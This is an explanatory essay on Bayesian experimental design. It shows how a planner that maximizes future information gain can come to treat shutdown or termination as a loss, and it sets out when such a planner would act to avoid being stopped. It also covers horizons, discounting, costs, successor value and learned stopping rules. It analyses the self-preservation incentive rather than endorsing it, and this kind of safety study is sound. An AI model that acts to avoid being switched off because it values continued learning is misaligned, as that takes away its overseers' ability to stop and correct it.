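# Why a system that values future information may avoid being stopped

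## What does it mean for a system to value future information?

Bayesian experimental design is the branch of statistics in which experimenters choose tests by how much they expect to learn from them. Software now makes that choice in some laboratories and on some robots. The method turns learning into a number to maximize. A system that maximizes learning over a long series of experiments learns nothing more once someone switches it off, so it might favour plans in which nobody does. This possibility is also relevant to proposals such as Scientist AI, which would build AI to understand the world without pursuing goals in it.

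Suppose a factory's newest battery cells lose capacity too fast, and an automated laboratory has to find out which of eight production steps is the cause. The system picks a test, robots build and cycle the test cells, instruments record the capacity, and software updates the probability that each step is the cause. Then the system picks the next test. A series of tests like this, in which each choice depends on the earlier results, is called a campaign.

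Laboratories of roughly this kind have existed for years. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes the loop of selecting, executing, measuring and updating that engineers now call a self-driving laboratory. Adam, a robot that King helped build, worked on yeast genetics. It held competing hypotheses in logical form, chose and ran experiments to tell them apart, and revised the probability of each. A successor, Eve, did something similar for early drug screening.

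### Measuring what a test teaches

The system's belief is a list of probabilities, one for each hypothesis about the fault. (The word implies nothing about convictions or an inner life.) At the start each of the eight steps has probability 1/8. A result changes these numbers by Bayes' rule, and the information gain of the result measures how far they moved. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old beliefs to the new:

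IG(y) = Σ p(h | y) · log [ p(h | y) / p(h) ]

Here p(h) is the probability of hypothesis h before the result y, p(h | y) is its probability afterwards, and the sum is over all hypotheses. The answer is in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural.

The system has to choose a test before it knows the result. So it takes each result the test could produce, works out the gain, and averages, weighting each gain by how probable that result is:

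EIG(x) = Σ p(y | x) · IG(y)

This is the expected information gain of experiment x. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed it as a design criterion in 1956, and Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk give it a central place in their 2024 survey of the field, *Optimal experimental design*.

Suppose the laboratory now builds cells with four of the eight suspect steps replaced by versions it trusts. If the fault disappears, one of those four steps caused it; otherwise, one of the other four did. Either way, four suspect steps remain, and the probability of each rises from 1/8 to 1/4. The sum then has four terms of 1/4 · log₂ 2, which add up to exactly one bit.

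Replacing a single step yields less information on average than replacing half of them. One time in eight, the test identifies the responsible step, a gain of three bits. The other seven times it rules out only one step, a gain of about 0.19 bits, so the average is 0.54 bits. In *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Single-Pixel Imaging using Reinforcement Learning*, Obando, Wang and colleagues (2026) work through the same search with a camera that must find one lit pixel. They show that covering half of the remaining candidates gives the highest expected gain at every step. With eight candidates, halving takes three tests, while checking one at a time takes between four and five on average.

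Expected information gain cannot be negative because it is an average of divergences between the system's old and new beliefs, and each divergence is zero if the beliefs don't change and positive if they do. A single result can still leave the system less certain, because a surprise may move its probabilities closer to even.

Some numbers make this less strange. Say the system gives 90% to a bad solvent and 10% to a bad coating, and a test that is right nine times in ten points to the coating. The odds are now even. Uncertainty, in the form of Shannon entropy, has gone up from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, yet the information gain is 0.74 bits, since the beliefs moved a long way. This result had only an 18% chance of occurring. The more likely one would have pushed the solvent to about 99%. Averaged over both, entropy falls by 0.21 bits, and that is also the expected information gain, since the two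 quantities always agree on average. (Obando and colleagues define the gain from a single result as the drop in entropy. On that definition one result can have a negative gain, but the expected value comes out the same.)

Not every automated laboratory aims to gain information. Lindley's measure suits an experiment whose purpose "is not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world", a phrase quoted in *Active Inference with People* (2026). A clinical trial that must also treat its patients well needs a different measure. According to *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025), Bayesian optimisation is the most widely used way to choose the next experiment in automated laboratories. This method typically searches for the settings that give the best value of a measured property, such as yield, and gains information in the process.

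Some systems do select purely on information, though. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes one that chose biology experiments by the expected information gain it computed from a language model's stated beliefs. Its first experiment yielded about 2.5 times as many bits of information as the best prompted model achieved.

### Choosing for now and choosing for later

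A greedy selector picks the experiment with the highest expected information gain now and ignores later experiments. A lookahead planner picks experiments to maximize expected information gain over the rest of the campaign. In the search for the faulty step, the two would behave identically, since halving is both the best single test and the best plan. They choose differently when an early experiment changes how much information later ones can provide.

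*Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (Huan and Marzouk, 2016) describes a simulation in which this happens. A vehicle can take two measurements to locate the source of a chemical plume. The air is calm for the first, but then a wind carries the plume to the right, past the vehicle's starting point. The greedy selector usually sends the vehicle left, towards the plume, and the vehicle then has to follow the plume back to the right. The lookahead planner usually sends the vehicle right from the start, which gives a poor first reading but puts it in position when the plume arrives.

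Over 1,000 simulated runs each, the planner averaged a score of 0.15 and the greedy selector 0.07. The score is information gain minus penalties for operating and moving the vehicle. The greedy selector's zigzag path incurs a large movement penalty, so some of the gap comes from movement rather than knowledge. Huan and colleagues' survey includes a harder version with four measurements in two dimensions, which also penalizes movement. In that version the planner scored 3.435, about 12% higher than the greedy selector's 3.057.

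Another of Huan and Marzouk's cases is closer to ordinary laboratory life. The vehicle carries a precise sensor, but may use it only once its uncertainty about the source has fallen below a threshold. The planner now drives left, at a higher travel cost, because a good first reading may unlock the better instrument. It succeeded in roughly 55% of runs. A plan that fixed both moves in advance, and so could not count on reacting to the first result, got there in 8%. (This comparison is with advance planning, not with greedy selection.)

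An early step may provide no information itself. Building a microscope, for example, reveals no facts about a cell. Hassoon and Dredze (2026), in *Capability-Gated Planning*, call such steps constructive experiments and note that a greedy selector gives them a score of zero. Any measurement that provides some information ranks higher, so the selector may keep taking easy but weakly informative readings and never build the microscope.

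Looking a few steps ahead helps only up to a point. For any fixed number of steps, Hassoon and Dredze construct a problem that requires a chain of preparations one step longer. On that problem, a planner that scores actions only by the information it can gain within the fixed number of steps can do arbitrarily worse than the best plan. Hassoon and Dredze designed these problems as worst cases and do not claim that real science often looks like them. But calibration, instrument building and getting access to data are familiar preparations, so it is easy to see why lookahead is appealing.

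Lookahead is hard to compute because the number of possible sequences of tests and results grows exponentially with the length of the campaign, and much of the research on sequential design therefore uses greedy methods. King likewise finds that practical systems use greedy information gain or a restricted form of lookahead. One way around this problem is to train a neural network beforehand and reward it for the total gain over a sequence. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) also recommends this objective because it accounts for the long-term effects of each choice. Obando and colleagues do this in simulation, and their networks learned to plan well, but only for two measurements on images of at most 16 pixels. Conclusions that depend on lookahead therefore apply fully to systems that are still hard to build at scale, and less strongly, or not at all, to many systems running today.

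### How far ahead, and at what weight

The horizon is the number of future steps the system takes into account. A greedy selector has a horizon of one. A planner with twenty tests left has a horizon of twenty, and on its last test it chooses as a greedy selector would. Huan and colleagues note that the best next experiment can differ depending on how many experiments remain, even when the beliefs are the same.

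Discounting shrinks later rewards. The designer picks a factor γ, no greater than one, and multiplies each reward by it once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a bit of information ten steps away counts as 0.35 bits today. With γ = 0.5, it counts as about a thousandth of a bit, and the planner is close to greedy however long its nominal horizon.

A value function puts these pieces together. For any situation the system might be in, it gives the total reward the system can expect from there on. "Situation" covers the beliefs and also physical facts, such as where the vehicle is or whether the microscope exists yet. If the system follows the best available plan, the value obeys a recursion:

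V(s) = max over x of E[ IG + γ · V(s′) ]

The system chooses the experiment x that maximizes the average of IG, the information it gains now, plus a discounted V(s′), the value of the situation s′ the experiment leads to. Any costs are subtracted from IG. A greedy selector considers only IG, so it differs from a lookahead planner only in ignoring V(s′).

Huan and colleagues show that, without discounting, the expected gains from the separate experiments in this recursion sum to the expected gain from the first beliefs to the last. The battery laboratory can gain one bit from each of three tests that halve the possibilities, and those three bits are all there is to learn about which step is at fault.

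Modellers usually represent the end of a campaign as an absorbing state, which the system cannot leave and in which it learns nothing more. For a planner that counts only information, being in that state therefore has zero value. This is a fair description of what happens when someone dismantles the laboratory, or wipes its records and gives the robots another job. Turning the laboratory off on Friday and restarting it on Monday with its records intact is a delay, since the system can continue learning.

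### Three ways for a campaign to end

Termination is any end of the campaign, and it can happen in three ways. A person may shut the system down, perhaps because the laboratory needs the robots elsewhere or somebody distrusts the results. A run or an instrument may fail. King observes that a robot can fail physically even when it issues the right command, and that a wrong command can damage equipment or waste scarce materials. Or the planner may end the campaign itself when further tests are no longer worth the resources they use.

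All three can lead to the same absorbing state, and a value function built only on information gives them the same score, but they are very different for the people in the building. The owners would want a planner to choose a lower furnace temperature to avoid wrecking the furnace, but they would not want it to choose experiments that keep the laboratory manager from using the switch.

The standard mathematics mostly leaves out early endings. Huan and colleagues assume a known and fixed number of experiments. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) describes this as the usual practice among lookahead methods, while greedy methods typically run until they exhaust a budget or meet some outside rule. A planner can prefer plans that avoid an early ending only if its model includes that possibility, either because a designer put it there or because the system learned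 it from experience.

A planner that values future information may have an instrumental incentive to keep operating. An instrumental incentive is a reason to want something only because it helps with something else. For example, the planner gains no information from building a microscope, but builds it for the measurements that follow. It could want to keep operating for the same kind of reason, since every later experiment needs a working system to run it.

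A planner can give lower scores to outcomes in which it is stopped without ever acting to avoid them. It will act only if an available action changes the chance of being stopped, its model includes that effect, and the benefit outweighs any time or information lost by taking the action. Even then, it will resist people only if the action that scores best works against them, and that action could just as well be running a furnace at a lower temperature.

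## Why does ending a campaign count as a loss?

So far, the recursion for the value of a situation has assumed that every experiment leads on to another. To include termination, give each experiment x a probability h(x) of ending the campaign. With probability 1 − h(x), the planner moves on to the next situation s′ and can still collect the value that remains there. Otherwise it enters the absorbing state, where the value is zero. Without discounting, the recursion becomes:

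V(s) = max over x of { EIG(x) + (1 − h(x)) · E[V(s′)] }

Here E[V(s′)], or C for short, is the continuation value averaged over the experiment's possible results. The formula assumes that the system gets its reading even from an experiment that ends the campaign, and that the reading doesn't affect whether the campaign ends.

Suppose the planner has its reading and the only open question is whether the campaign continues. The planner expects C more bits if it continues and none if it ends, so ending it means an expected loss of C bits. This is the only sense in which ending the campaign is a loss. The derivation doesn't assume that the planner fears death or has a separate goal of survival.

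By the same formula, an action that lowers h by δ and changes nothing else raises the plan's value by δ · C. With three bits still to gain, cutting the risk of a breakdown from 10% to 4% is worth 0.18 bits, so the planner should do it if doing so loses less than 0.18 bits elsewhere. δ · C is an upper limit on the benefit, because the planner may already have another way to avoid the danger.

A greedy selector drops the second term, as Huan and Marzouk show, and h appears only in that term. Even a perfectly accurate estimate of the chance that a test will wreck the laboratory would therefore have no effect on the selector's choice.

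### Why the value afterwards is zero

Setting the value after termination to zero is natural when the planner counts only information, but this choice can affect whether an agent avoids termination. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) model death for idealized reward-maximizing agents as an absorbing state with a reward of zero. They prove that if all other rewards are zero or more, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that leads to certain death, provided some other action has positive value. If all other rewards are negative, the agent seeks certain death when it can.

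Adding the same constant to every reward usually makes no difference to what an agent does. Here it does, because the reward after death stays at zero while the others move. A designer who scored each test as its information gain minus three bits would make a two-bit test worth −1, and the planner would do best to end the campaign as soon as possible. Expected information gain is never negative, so a planner that maximizes it without such a subtraction is on the self-preserving side of this result. (Experiments also have real costs, which can push the continuation value down to zero.)

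### Risk over several steps

Over several experiments, the chances of continuing multiply. *Bi-objective trail-planning* uses the same arithmetic for robots that visit a series of sites in a dangerous place: in *Bi-objective trail-planning for a robot team orienteering in a hazardous environment* (2024), the chance that a robot reaches a given site is the product of its chances of surviving each leg of the route. If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the expected gains from three experiments, the plan is worth:

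g₁ + (1 − h₁) · g₂ + (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) · g₃

With a 10% risk of termination at each step, the eleventh experiment counts for about 35% of its expected gain. A discount factor of 0.9 would give it the same weight, so a constant risk has the same effect on a plan as discounting.

Bellman and Lehman (1953) studied this trade-off long before automated laboratories existed. *A Functional Equation in the Theory of Dynamic Programming and Its Generalizations* describes two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and one mining machine. Each round, the owner chooses a mine, and the machine either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold left there or breaks beyond repair and extracts nothing. The best policy is to choose the mine with the higher ratio of expected yield that round to the chance that the machine breaks there.

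Say Anaconda would yield 30 units with a 10% risk of a break, and Bonanza 10 units with a 2% risk. The ratios of expected yield to risk are 27/0.1 = 270 for Anaconda and 9.8/0.02 = 490 for Bonanza, so the owner should start with Bonanza, although it yields only a third as much. Over one round at each mine, starting with Bonanza yields 36.3 units on average and starting with Anaconda yields 35.8, because starting with the safer mine leaves a better chance of getting to use the other.

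Bellman and Lehman warn that this simple rule does not hold in general, and it doesn't carry over directly to experiments. Taking gold from one mine doesn't affect the other, but two tests for the same fault reduce the same uncertainty. The rule is also for an owner who can keep mining until the machine breaks, and a limit on the number of rounds can change the answer.

### An example with 16 faults

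Suppose a machine has one of 16 equally likely faults, so there are four bits to learn. Test A sorts the remaining candidates into four equal groups and identifies the group that contains the fault, which gives two bits. However, it breaks the instrument with probability p just after the reading. Test B sorts the candidates into two equal groups, which gives one bit, and doesn't break the instrument. Both tests need the same instrument, and nobody can repair it during the campaign.

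With time for only one test, the planner takes A at any p, because a broken instrument has no further use.

With time for two runs, starting with A gives two bits, and another two if the instrument survives, for an expected total of 2 + (1 − p) · 2 = 4 − 2p bits. Starting with B and then running A gives three bits for certain, because any break comes after the last reading. The planner therefore starts with B when p is above 1/2.

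With time for three, doing B twice and then A gives all four bits. Starting with A is still worth 4 − 2p, so the planner starts with B whenever p is above zero.

| Tests available | Bits if A comes first | Bits if B comes first | When the planner starts with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Never |
| 2 | 4 − 2p | 3 | p above 1/2 |
| 3 | 4 − 2p | 4 | p above 0 |

The greedy selector starts with A in every row. At p = 0.9, it averages 2.2 bits whether there is time for two tests or three, while the planner gets 3 bits with two tests and 4 with three.

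The planner still runs the dangerous test, but it does so last, when breaking the instrument no longer loses it any information. With two tests and p = 0.6, the planner has a 60% chance of breaking the instrument, compared with 84% for the greedy selector. The owners may find 60% a poor result, but the planner's score doesn't include the instrument's value to them.

The example also shows why δ · C is an upper limit. Take the two-test case with p = 0.4, and suppose a gentler version of A has only a 10% chance of breaking the instrument. Starting with A is now worth 3.8 bits instead of 3.2, and the 0.6-bit improvement equals the reduction in risk (0.3) times the two bits at stake. If p had been 0.8, the planner would have started with B and collected three bits, so the gentler test would add only 0.8 bits, less than the limit of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 bits.

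### What happens to the information already gained?

A designer can reward information after each experiment, for how far that experiment moves the system's beliefs, or once at the end, for the distance between the first beliefs and the last. Shen and Huan (2021) prove in *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* that, for any policy, both ways give the same expected total. This suggests that the second way need not make termination much worse, even though the system receives its whole reward at the end.

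Two experiments are enough to see why. Let p₀ be the initial beliefs, p₁ the beliefs after the first experiment and p₂ the beliefs after the second. The reward at the end splits into two sums over the hypotheses:

Σ p₂ log(p₂ / p₀) = Σ p₂ log(p₂ / p₁) + Σ p₂ log(p₁ / p₀)

The first sum on the right is the information gain of the second experiment. Under Bayes' rule, the system can't expect to change its mind in a particular direction, so the beliefs it might hold after the second experiment average out to its current beliefs. Averaging the other sum over the second experiment's possible results therefore replaces p₂ with p₁, which gives the information gain of the first experiment.

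The two rewards agree only on average. The laboratory in the earlier example gives a 90% probability to a bad solvent and 10% to a bad coating, and its test is right nine times in ten. If the first test points to the coating, the two causes become equally likely. If a second test then points to the solvent, the probabilities return to 90% and 10%. Rewarding each step gives 0.74 + 0.53 = 1.27 bits for the two tests, while rewarding the end gives nothing because the beliefs finished where they started. Averaged over all possible results of two tests, both methods give 0.33 bits.

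Shen, Dong and Huan (2023), in *Variational Sequential Optimal Experimental Design using Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to experiments for choosing between competing models or predicting some other quantity. Both proofs assume a fixed number of experiments. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* removes that assumption and lets the policy determine when to stop.

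In the proof of this last version, the value under the end reward at any point in the campaign equals A + V, where A is what the system has accumulated so far and V is the value under step-by-step rewards. If the campaign stops now, the system keeps A. If it continues, the system expects A + C, where C is the further gain it expects. Stopping therefore loses C under either reward method. For example, a planner that has gained 50 bits and expects one more loses one bit by stopping.

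This holds only if the system receives its end reward no matter when the campaign ends. Suppose the code computes the reward after experiment 20, but somebody shuts the system down after experiment 12. If the code records a zero, the planner loses A as well as C. Two programs that reward the same quantity in a full campaign could therefore create very different incentives around an early shutdown.

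### When termination destroys data

Information can also be physically lost if the system fails before anyone receives its results. If the planner is supposed to get knowledge to other people and termination destroys unreported data worth D, the loss grows from C to C + D, and an action that lowers h by δ is worth up to δ · (C + D).

In the 16-fault example, suppose that a break also wipes all the readings, including the latest, and that the system reports only at the end. With one test, A is now worth 2(1 − p) bits, so the planner chooses B once p is above 1/2. Before, it chose A at any p. With two tests, it gives up A altogether once p is above 1/3 and settles for two safe bits. (The gold mines lie between these cases, since a break there loses the current round's gold but none of the gold from earlier rounds.)

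*PRoID* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2026) simulates this problem with teams of robots that map buildings and must bring their data back to a base station. Each robot compares the data it would deliver per unit of time if it returned now with the rate it predicts if it explores further first. In the failure-aware version, the robot multiplies each rate by the probability that it survives long enough to deliver.

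Under the milder of the two failure settings, a robot has about a 42% chance of lasting the full mission. Teams of two that returned only at the end delivered 18.8% of the map on average, down from 58.4% when robots never failed. Failure-aware teams delivered 42.8%. In one run, a failure-aware robot turned back at step 320 even though the plain comparison of rates favoured exploring.

In the simulation, the chance of failure depends only on time, so these robots cannot make themselves last longer. They protect the data by delivering it sooner. Once a robot has reported, D is zero and a failure only prevents further exploration.

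### When will the planner avoid termination?

Ending the campaign has a cost for the planner whenever C is positive. For the planner to act on that cost takes more. If termination destroys no data, all of these conditions must hold:

1. The planner's model includes termination.
2. Its choices can change the chance of termination.
3. It looks past the next experiment.
4. It expects to learn more if the campaign continues.
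5. It counts only what it learns itself.

If its model leaves out termination, the two-test planner assigns four bits to starting with A, whatever the true value of p. It will therefore start with A even at p = 0.9, and average 2.2 bits when it could have had three.

Knowing about a danger is not enough if the danger never enters the score. Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *When Information is Worth the Risk*, study robots that map hazards such as fire or mines, so every robot has an estimate of how dangerous each square is. From these estimates they calculate the chance that a path destroys the robot:

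R = 1 − Π (1 − b · ℓ)

Here b is the probability that a square contains a hazard, ℓ is the chance that the hazard destroys a robot that meets it, and the product runs over the squares on the path. A path of three squares, each with b = 0.2 and ℓ = 0.5, has a 27% chance of failure. One objective in the comparison scores a path by its expected information alone and ignores R. Another subtracts η · R from that score, where the designer chooses the weight η. The robot has the same beliefs under both objectives, but only the second lets it reject an informative path for being dangerous.

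In the recursion, the weight on risk is the continuation value, so nobody has to choose it. In the 16-fault example, a penalty of η = 2 bits reproduces the planner's choice exactly when two tests are left, but the right penalty falls to zero when only one is left. A robot with a fixed penalty would therefore stay cautious on its last test, when it has no more information to lose.

A model can also include termination implicitly. Martin and colleagues consider agents whose probabilities for the next observation add up to less than one. If they add up to 0.9, the agent plans as if it had a 10% chance of dying and receiving zero reward afterwards. Agents have trouble learning this chance from experience, however, because they only ever observe that they have survived. Martin and colleagues prove that, for one idealized learning agent, the estimated chance of death falls towards zero along its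 actual path, whatever the true risk.

If the planner cannot influence whether the campaign ends early, an early end is still a loss, but the planner no longer acts to avoid it. For example, if both tests break the instrument with the same probability p, starting with A is worth 4 − 2p and starting with B is worth 3 − 2p, so the planner starts with A whatever p is. If anything, a risk it cannot change gives it a reason to collect the largest gains first.

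How much the planner can influence the end of a campaign depends on what causes it. A person's decision to stop the planner may depend on what they see and think, so human control of the switch is a separate problem.

Shortening the planner's horizon also removes the avoidance. With a horizon of one test, the planner always starts with A. Discounting has a similar effect. With a discount factor γ and two tests, starting with B is worth 1 + 2γ and starting with A is worth 2 + 2γ(1 − p). The planner therefore starts with B only if p is above 1/(2γ), which is impossible when γ is 1/2 or less.

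Ending a campaign is no loss to a planner that expects to learn nothing more. For a fixed list of hypotheses, the continuation value can never exceed the remaining uncertainty, measured as entropy. With 16 equally likely faults, this limit is four bits, and it falls to two after two runs of test B. The limit on the incentive to continue therefore tends to fall as the campaign succeeds. A planner told to learn everything it can about batteries has a much higher limit and may never come close to learning it all.

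The loss depends on the planner's estimate of how much more it would learn, which can be wrong. If the true fault isn't on its list, the planner may assign full probability to a false answer and no value to continuing, even though there is a lot left to discover.

The last condition concerns whose knowledge counts. The standard formula measures changes in the system's own beliefs, so anything that other people or machines learn after it stops is worth zero. Suppose instead that the planner also values what a successor or a human team would learn, and call that W. The recursion becomes:

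V(s) = max over x of { EIG(x) + (1 − h(x)) · C + h(x) · W }

The loss from termination is now C − W. If a technician has a spare instrument and can run the second test just as well, W equals C and the loss is zero, so the two-test planner starts with A at any p and expects four bits. Even a technician who can only run test B by hand is enough to change the planner's choice, because starting with A is then worth 4 − p bits, which is never less than the three bits it would get by starting with B. If the human team would do better than the system, W is larger than C, and the planner does best by handing over.

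For this to work, the successor needs the earlier results, since a team that restarts from 16 faults must first relearn what the system knew. Kim and colleagues include this kind of handover, in which a robot returning to base can pass its data to a closer teammate and then resume exploring. The team's score depends on the map that reaches the base, whichever robot delivers it. In tests with three robots and no failures, turning off the handover reduced the delivered map from 67.9% to 59.8%.

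A shared score can also make an individual robot expendable. *Bi-objective trail-planning for a robot team orienteering in a hazardous environment* explicitly allows plans in which one robot faces a much higher risk of destruction than another. When a robot is destroyed, the team still loses whatever the other robots cannot make up, so the planner becomes indifferent to being replaced only when W matches C.

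## When would the planner choose to stop by itself?

If experiments are free, a planner that values only information can never do strictly better by stopping. Stopping now yields no further information, while running one more experiment first yields an expected information gain that is never negative. The two options tie only when no remaining experiment could change the planner's beliefs.

In decision theory, I. J. Good proved a similar result in 1967 for agents that want evidence only to make better decisions. A coherent agent of this kind always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the proof in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. But evidence is worth nothing to such an agent if it couldn't change the decision. Suppose two production steps are still equally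 suspect, and the factory will replace both whatever the next test shows. The factory has no use for the test, but a planner that maximizes information still scores it at one bit.

The risk of a breakdown doesn't usually make stopping attractive either. If a breakdown only prevents later experiments, stopping prevents them too, so a risky experiment is still better than none. Stopping can be better when a breakdown also destroys earlier results. Thomas Ferguson's textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* illustrates the same problem with a burglar who loses everything if caught and wants to retire in time. The solution, in the chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, is to retire once the total haul reaches βμ/(1 − β), where β is the chance of getting away with each burglary and μ is the average haul.

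A system that gains one bit per experiment, with a 10% chance each time of losing all its data, should stop at nine bits. One more experiment would bring the total to ten, but with only a 90% chance of keeping them. If the system can report its data as it goes, this reason to stop disappears.

### Charging for experiments

Most real experiments use time and materials, so a designer can subtract a penalty for them from the information gain. The penalty has to be in the same units as the gain, so the designer must decide how many bits or nats an hour of furnace time is worth.

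Suppose the laboratory wants to know one number, such as the average capacity of a new type of cell. Its initial belief is a normal distribution with a variance of 9, and each reading has a random error with a variance of 1. After k readings the variance is 9/(1 + 9k), whatever the readings were, and the total expected information gain is:

½ ln(1 + 9k) nats

With a cost of 0.15 nats per reading, the campaign looks like this:

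| Reading | Expected gain | Gain minus cost | Continuation value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.151 | 1.001 | 0.215 |
| 2 | 0.321 | 0.171 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.194 | 0.044 | −0.011 |
| 4 | 0.139 | −0.011 | −0.041 |

The planner stops after three readings, because the fourth costs more than it is worth. If readings were free, it would never stop. The hundredth reading still adds 0.005 nats, and the total grows without limit, since more readings can always narrow down a continuous quantity a little further. (The 16-fault machine was different because it had only four bits to learn.)

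Here the planner only has to compare the value of the next reading with its cost. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* proves that this one-step comparison is optimal in a campaign of limited length if, once it favours stopping, it will continue to do so whatever the later results are. The proof works backwards from the last decision. If the comparison favours stopping now, it will also favour stopping then, so the value of reaching the last decision is the value of stopping there. The decision before it therefore reduces to the same one-step comparison, and so does each earlier decision back to the present.

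Preparatory steps violate this condition. Suppose that after the third reading the laboratory could recalibrate its sensor, with the same 0.15-nat penalty as a reading, and cut the error variance from 1 to 0.1. Recalibrating provides no information itself, so a planner that looks one step ahead ends the campaign. But the next reading after recalibration would add 0.72 nats, which exceeds the combined penalty of 0.30 nats, so a planner that looks two steps ahead continues.

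### A general rule for stopping

Cheng and Huan set out the general version in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*. At each stage the planner either stops or picks another experiment, up to a fixed maximum number. They prove that, for any given way of choosing experiments, the best rule is to stop when the reward for stopping is at least the expected reward for continuing. If the system receives its rewards step by step, stopping adds nothing, so it should stop when the continuation value C is zero or less. For a planner that also chooses the best experiments:

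C(s) = max over x of { EIG(x) − c(x) + E[max(0, C(s′))] }

This is the earlier recursion with a cost c(x) for each experiment and no accidental terminations. It includes the term max(0, C(s′)) because the planner can see the result before deciding whether to stop. The planner stops when continuing is worth no more than stopping, so even with zero-cost experiments it stops once it has nothing left to learn.

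Many laboratories use a simpler rule and stop when some measure passes a fixed threshold. Cheng and Huan illustrate the problem with this rule using three campaigns of up to six experiments and a threshold of 1.8 on the accumulated reward. One campaign crosses the threshold after its first experiment and stops, although the reward would have been higher after two or three. Another never crosses it and continues past its peak, and the third stops near its peak only by luck.

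A threshold rule stops the system based on what it has already achieved, rather than what it would gain by continuing. In the capacity example, a rule that stops when the variance falls below 0.5 always takes two readings, which is too few at a cost of 0.15 and too many at a cost of 0.35.

Bayesian optimisation, which searches for good settings rather than for information, has the same difficulty. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping when no untested setting has an expected improvement worth the cost of testing it. The paper proves that, with either of two methods for choosing settings, this rule does at least as well on average as stopping right after the first evaluation, once costs are included. In its experiments, many existing combinations of selection method and stopping rule did worse than stopping after the first evaluation.

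A language model can also judge whether continuing is worthwhile. The laboratory agent in *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) had to find a liquid mixture whose droplets met a surface at an angle within one degree of 65°. It reached 67.8°, concluded that the available reagents probably couldn't reach the target, and recommended changing the formulation. If it had followed a rule to stop only at the target, it would have kept using up reagents.

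### What happened in three simulated problems

Cheng and Huan trained neural networks to choose both the experiments and the stopping point, and tried them on three problems. The simplest is the capacity example with a signal three times as strong, so the total gain is ½ ln(1 + 81k). The exact answers are known, and the table gives the net reward in nats for each number of experiments:

| Cost per experiment | 1 experiment | 2 experiments | 3 experiments | 4 experiments |
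|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.203 | 2.547 | 2.749 | 2.892 |
| 0.25 | 1.953 | 2.047 | 1.999 | 1.892 |
| 0.5 | 1.703 | 1.547 | 1.249 | 0.892 |

The best choice is therefore to use every allowed experiment when experiments are free, to stop after two at a cost of 0.25, and to stop after one at a cost of 0.5. The networks learned roughly this behaviour but had more trouble at 0.25, where two and three experiments are almost equally good.

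In the second problem, the measurement depends nonlinearly on the unknown quantity, so the value of another experiment depends on the results so far. The networks again ran nearly all three experiments when experiments were free and about one when the cost was 0.5. A threshold rule stopped after about two and earned less. When up to five experiments were allowed at a cost of 0.2, the networks stopped after about two.

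The third problem is a search for a source of contamination, much like the earlier plume example, with at most four measurements. When measurements carried no penalty, the networks learned to take all four. When each measurement reduced the reward by 0.5, the networks that Cheng and Huan trained in the ordinary way stopped after an average of about 2.4 measurements. Those trained with a modified method averaged slightly more than three and earned a substantially higher reward.

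One simulated source shows how large the difference can be. The ordinary policy stopped after two measurements with an information gain of 0.436, which left −0.564 after costs. The other policy made different moves from the start, took three measurements and gained 3.698, or 2.198 after costs. (This is a single illustrative run, and at a cost of 0.8 the two training methods ended up with similar rewards.)

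### Why training can make a planner stop too early

The stopping rule needs the continuation value, which a network has to learn from experience. Early in training, the system chooses poor experiments that yield little information, so it estimates that continuing is worth little and stops. It then never gets data from a good third or fourth experiment, so nothing corrects its low estimate.

Cheng and Huan's remedy is a curriculum that overrides the system's decisions to stop, almost every time early in training and almost never by the end. Once trained, the system follows its own rule without any overrides. In the contamination problem, a schedule that allowed stopping too soon gave unstable or worse results.

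A general-purpose reinforcement learning method that treats stopping as another action didn't reliably learn to continue to the maximum, even on the simplest problem with free experiments, where doing so is always best.

A planner trained to maximize information therefore does not necessarily favour continuing. If it underestimates how much information continuing would yield, any incentive to avoid being stopped is weaker. I am wary of counting this error as protection, because it also deprives the developers of information, which gives them good reason to train it away.

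Errors in the other direction also occur. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested a small language model, Qwen3-8B, that could either answer a question directly or search for information first, with a penalty for searching that varied by question. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, the model searched 97.7% of the time, almost regardless of the penalty. With reasoning on, it searched 61.4% of the time but adjusted only weakly to the penalty. On a coding task, a version trained by reinforcement learning always ran a test before its first attempt, however large the penalty for testing.

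The same model can follow the best policy when it is given the right probabilities. In a puzzle with a prize in one of three boxes, it could pay to check a box or commit to a guess. It matched the best policy in 23% of cases, and in 94% when the prompt included the probability that each box held the prize. All these tasks reward correct answers, not information, so the excessive searching looks more like a poorly calibrated habit than a sign that the model values information for its own sake.

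### Stopping when someone else decides

A planner that would choose to stop after three readings may still lose by being stopped after one. In the capacity example, it loses 0.215 nats if it is stopped from outside after the first reading, even after counting what it saves by stopping early. The loss falls to 0.044 nats after the second reading and to zero after the third, when the planner would stop anyway. An action after the first reading that removed a 20% chance of an outside stop would therefore be worth up to 0.043 nats.

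A higher penalty per reading reduces the planner's loss from being stopped, so penalizing continuation is a possible safety measure. With no penalty and a maximum of ten readings, stopping the planner after the first loses 1.10 nats. A penalty of 0.35 per reading reduces that loss to zero.

The planner chooses to stop at the same point as the manager only if its costs and beliefs favor stopping there. If the manager's reasons for stopping don't appear in the planner's model, its continuation value can still be positive when the manager wants it to stop. Cheng and Huan's experiments don't cover this case. The only ending they impose is a maximum number of experiments, which is fixed in advance and can't be changed by the system.

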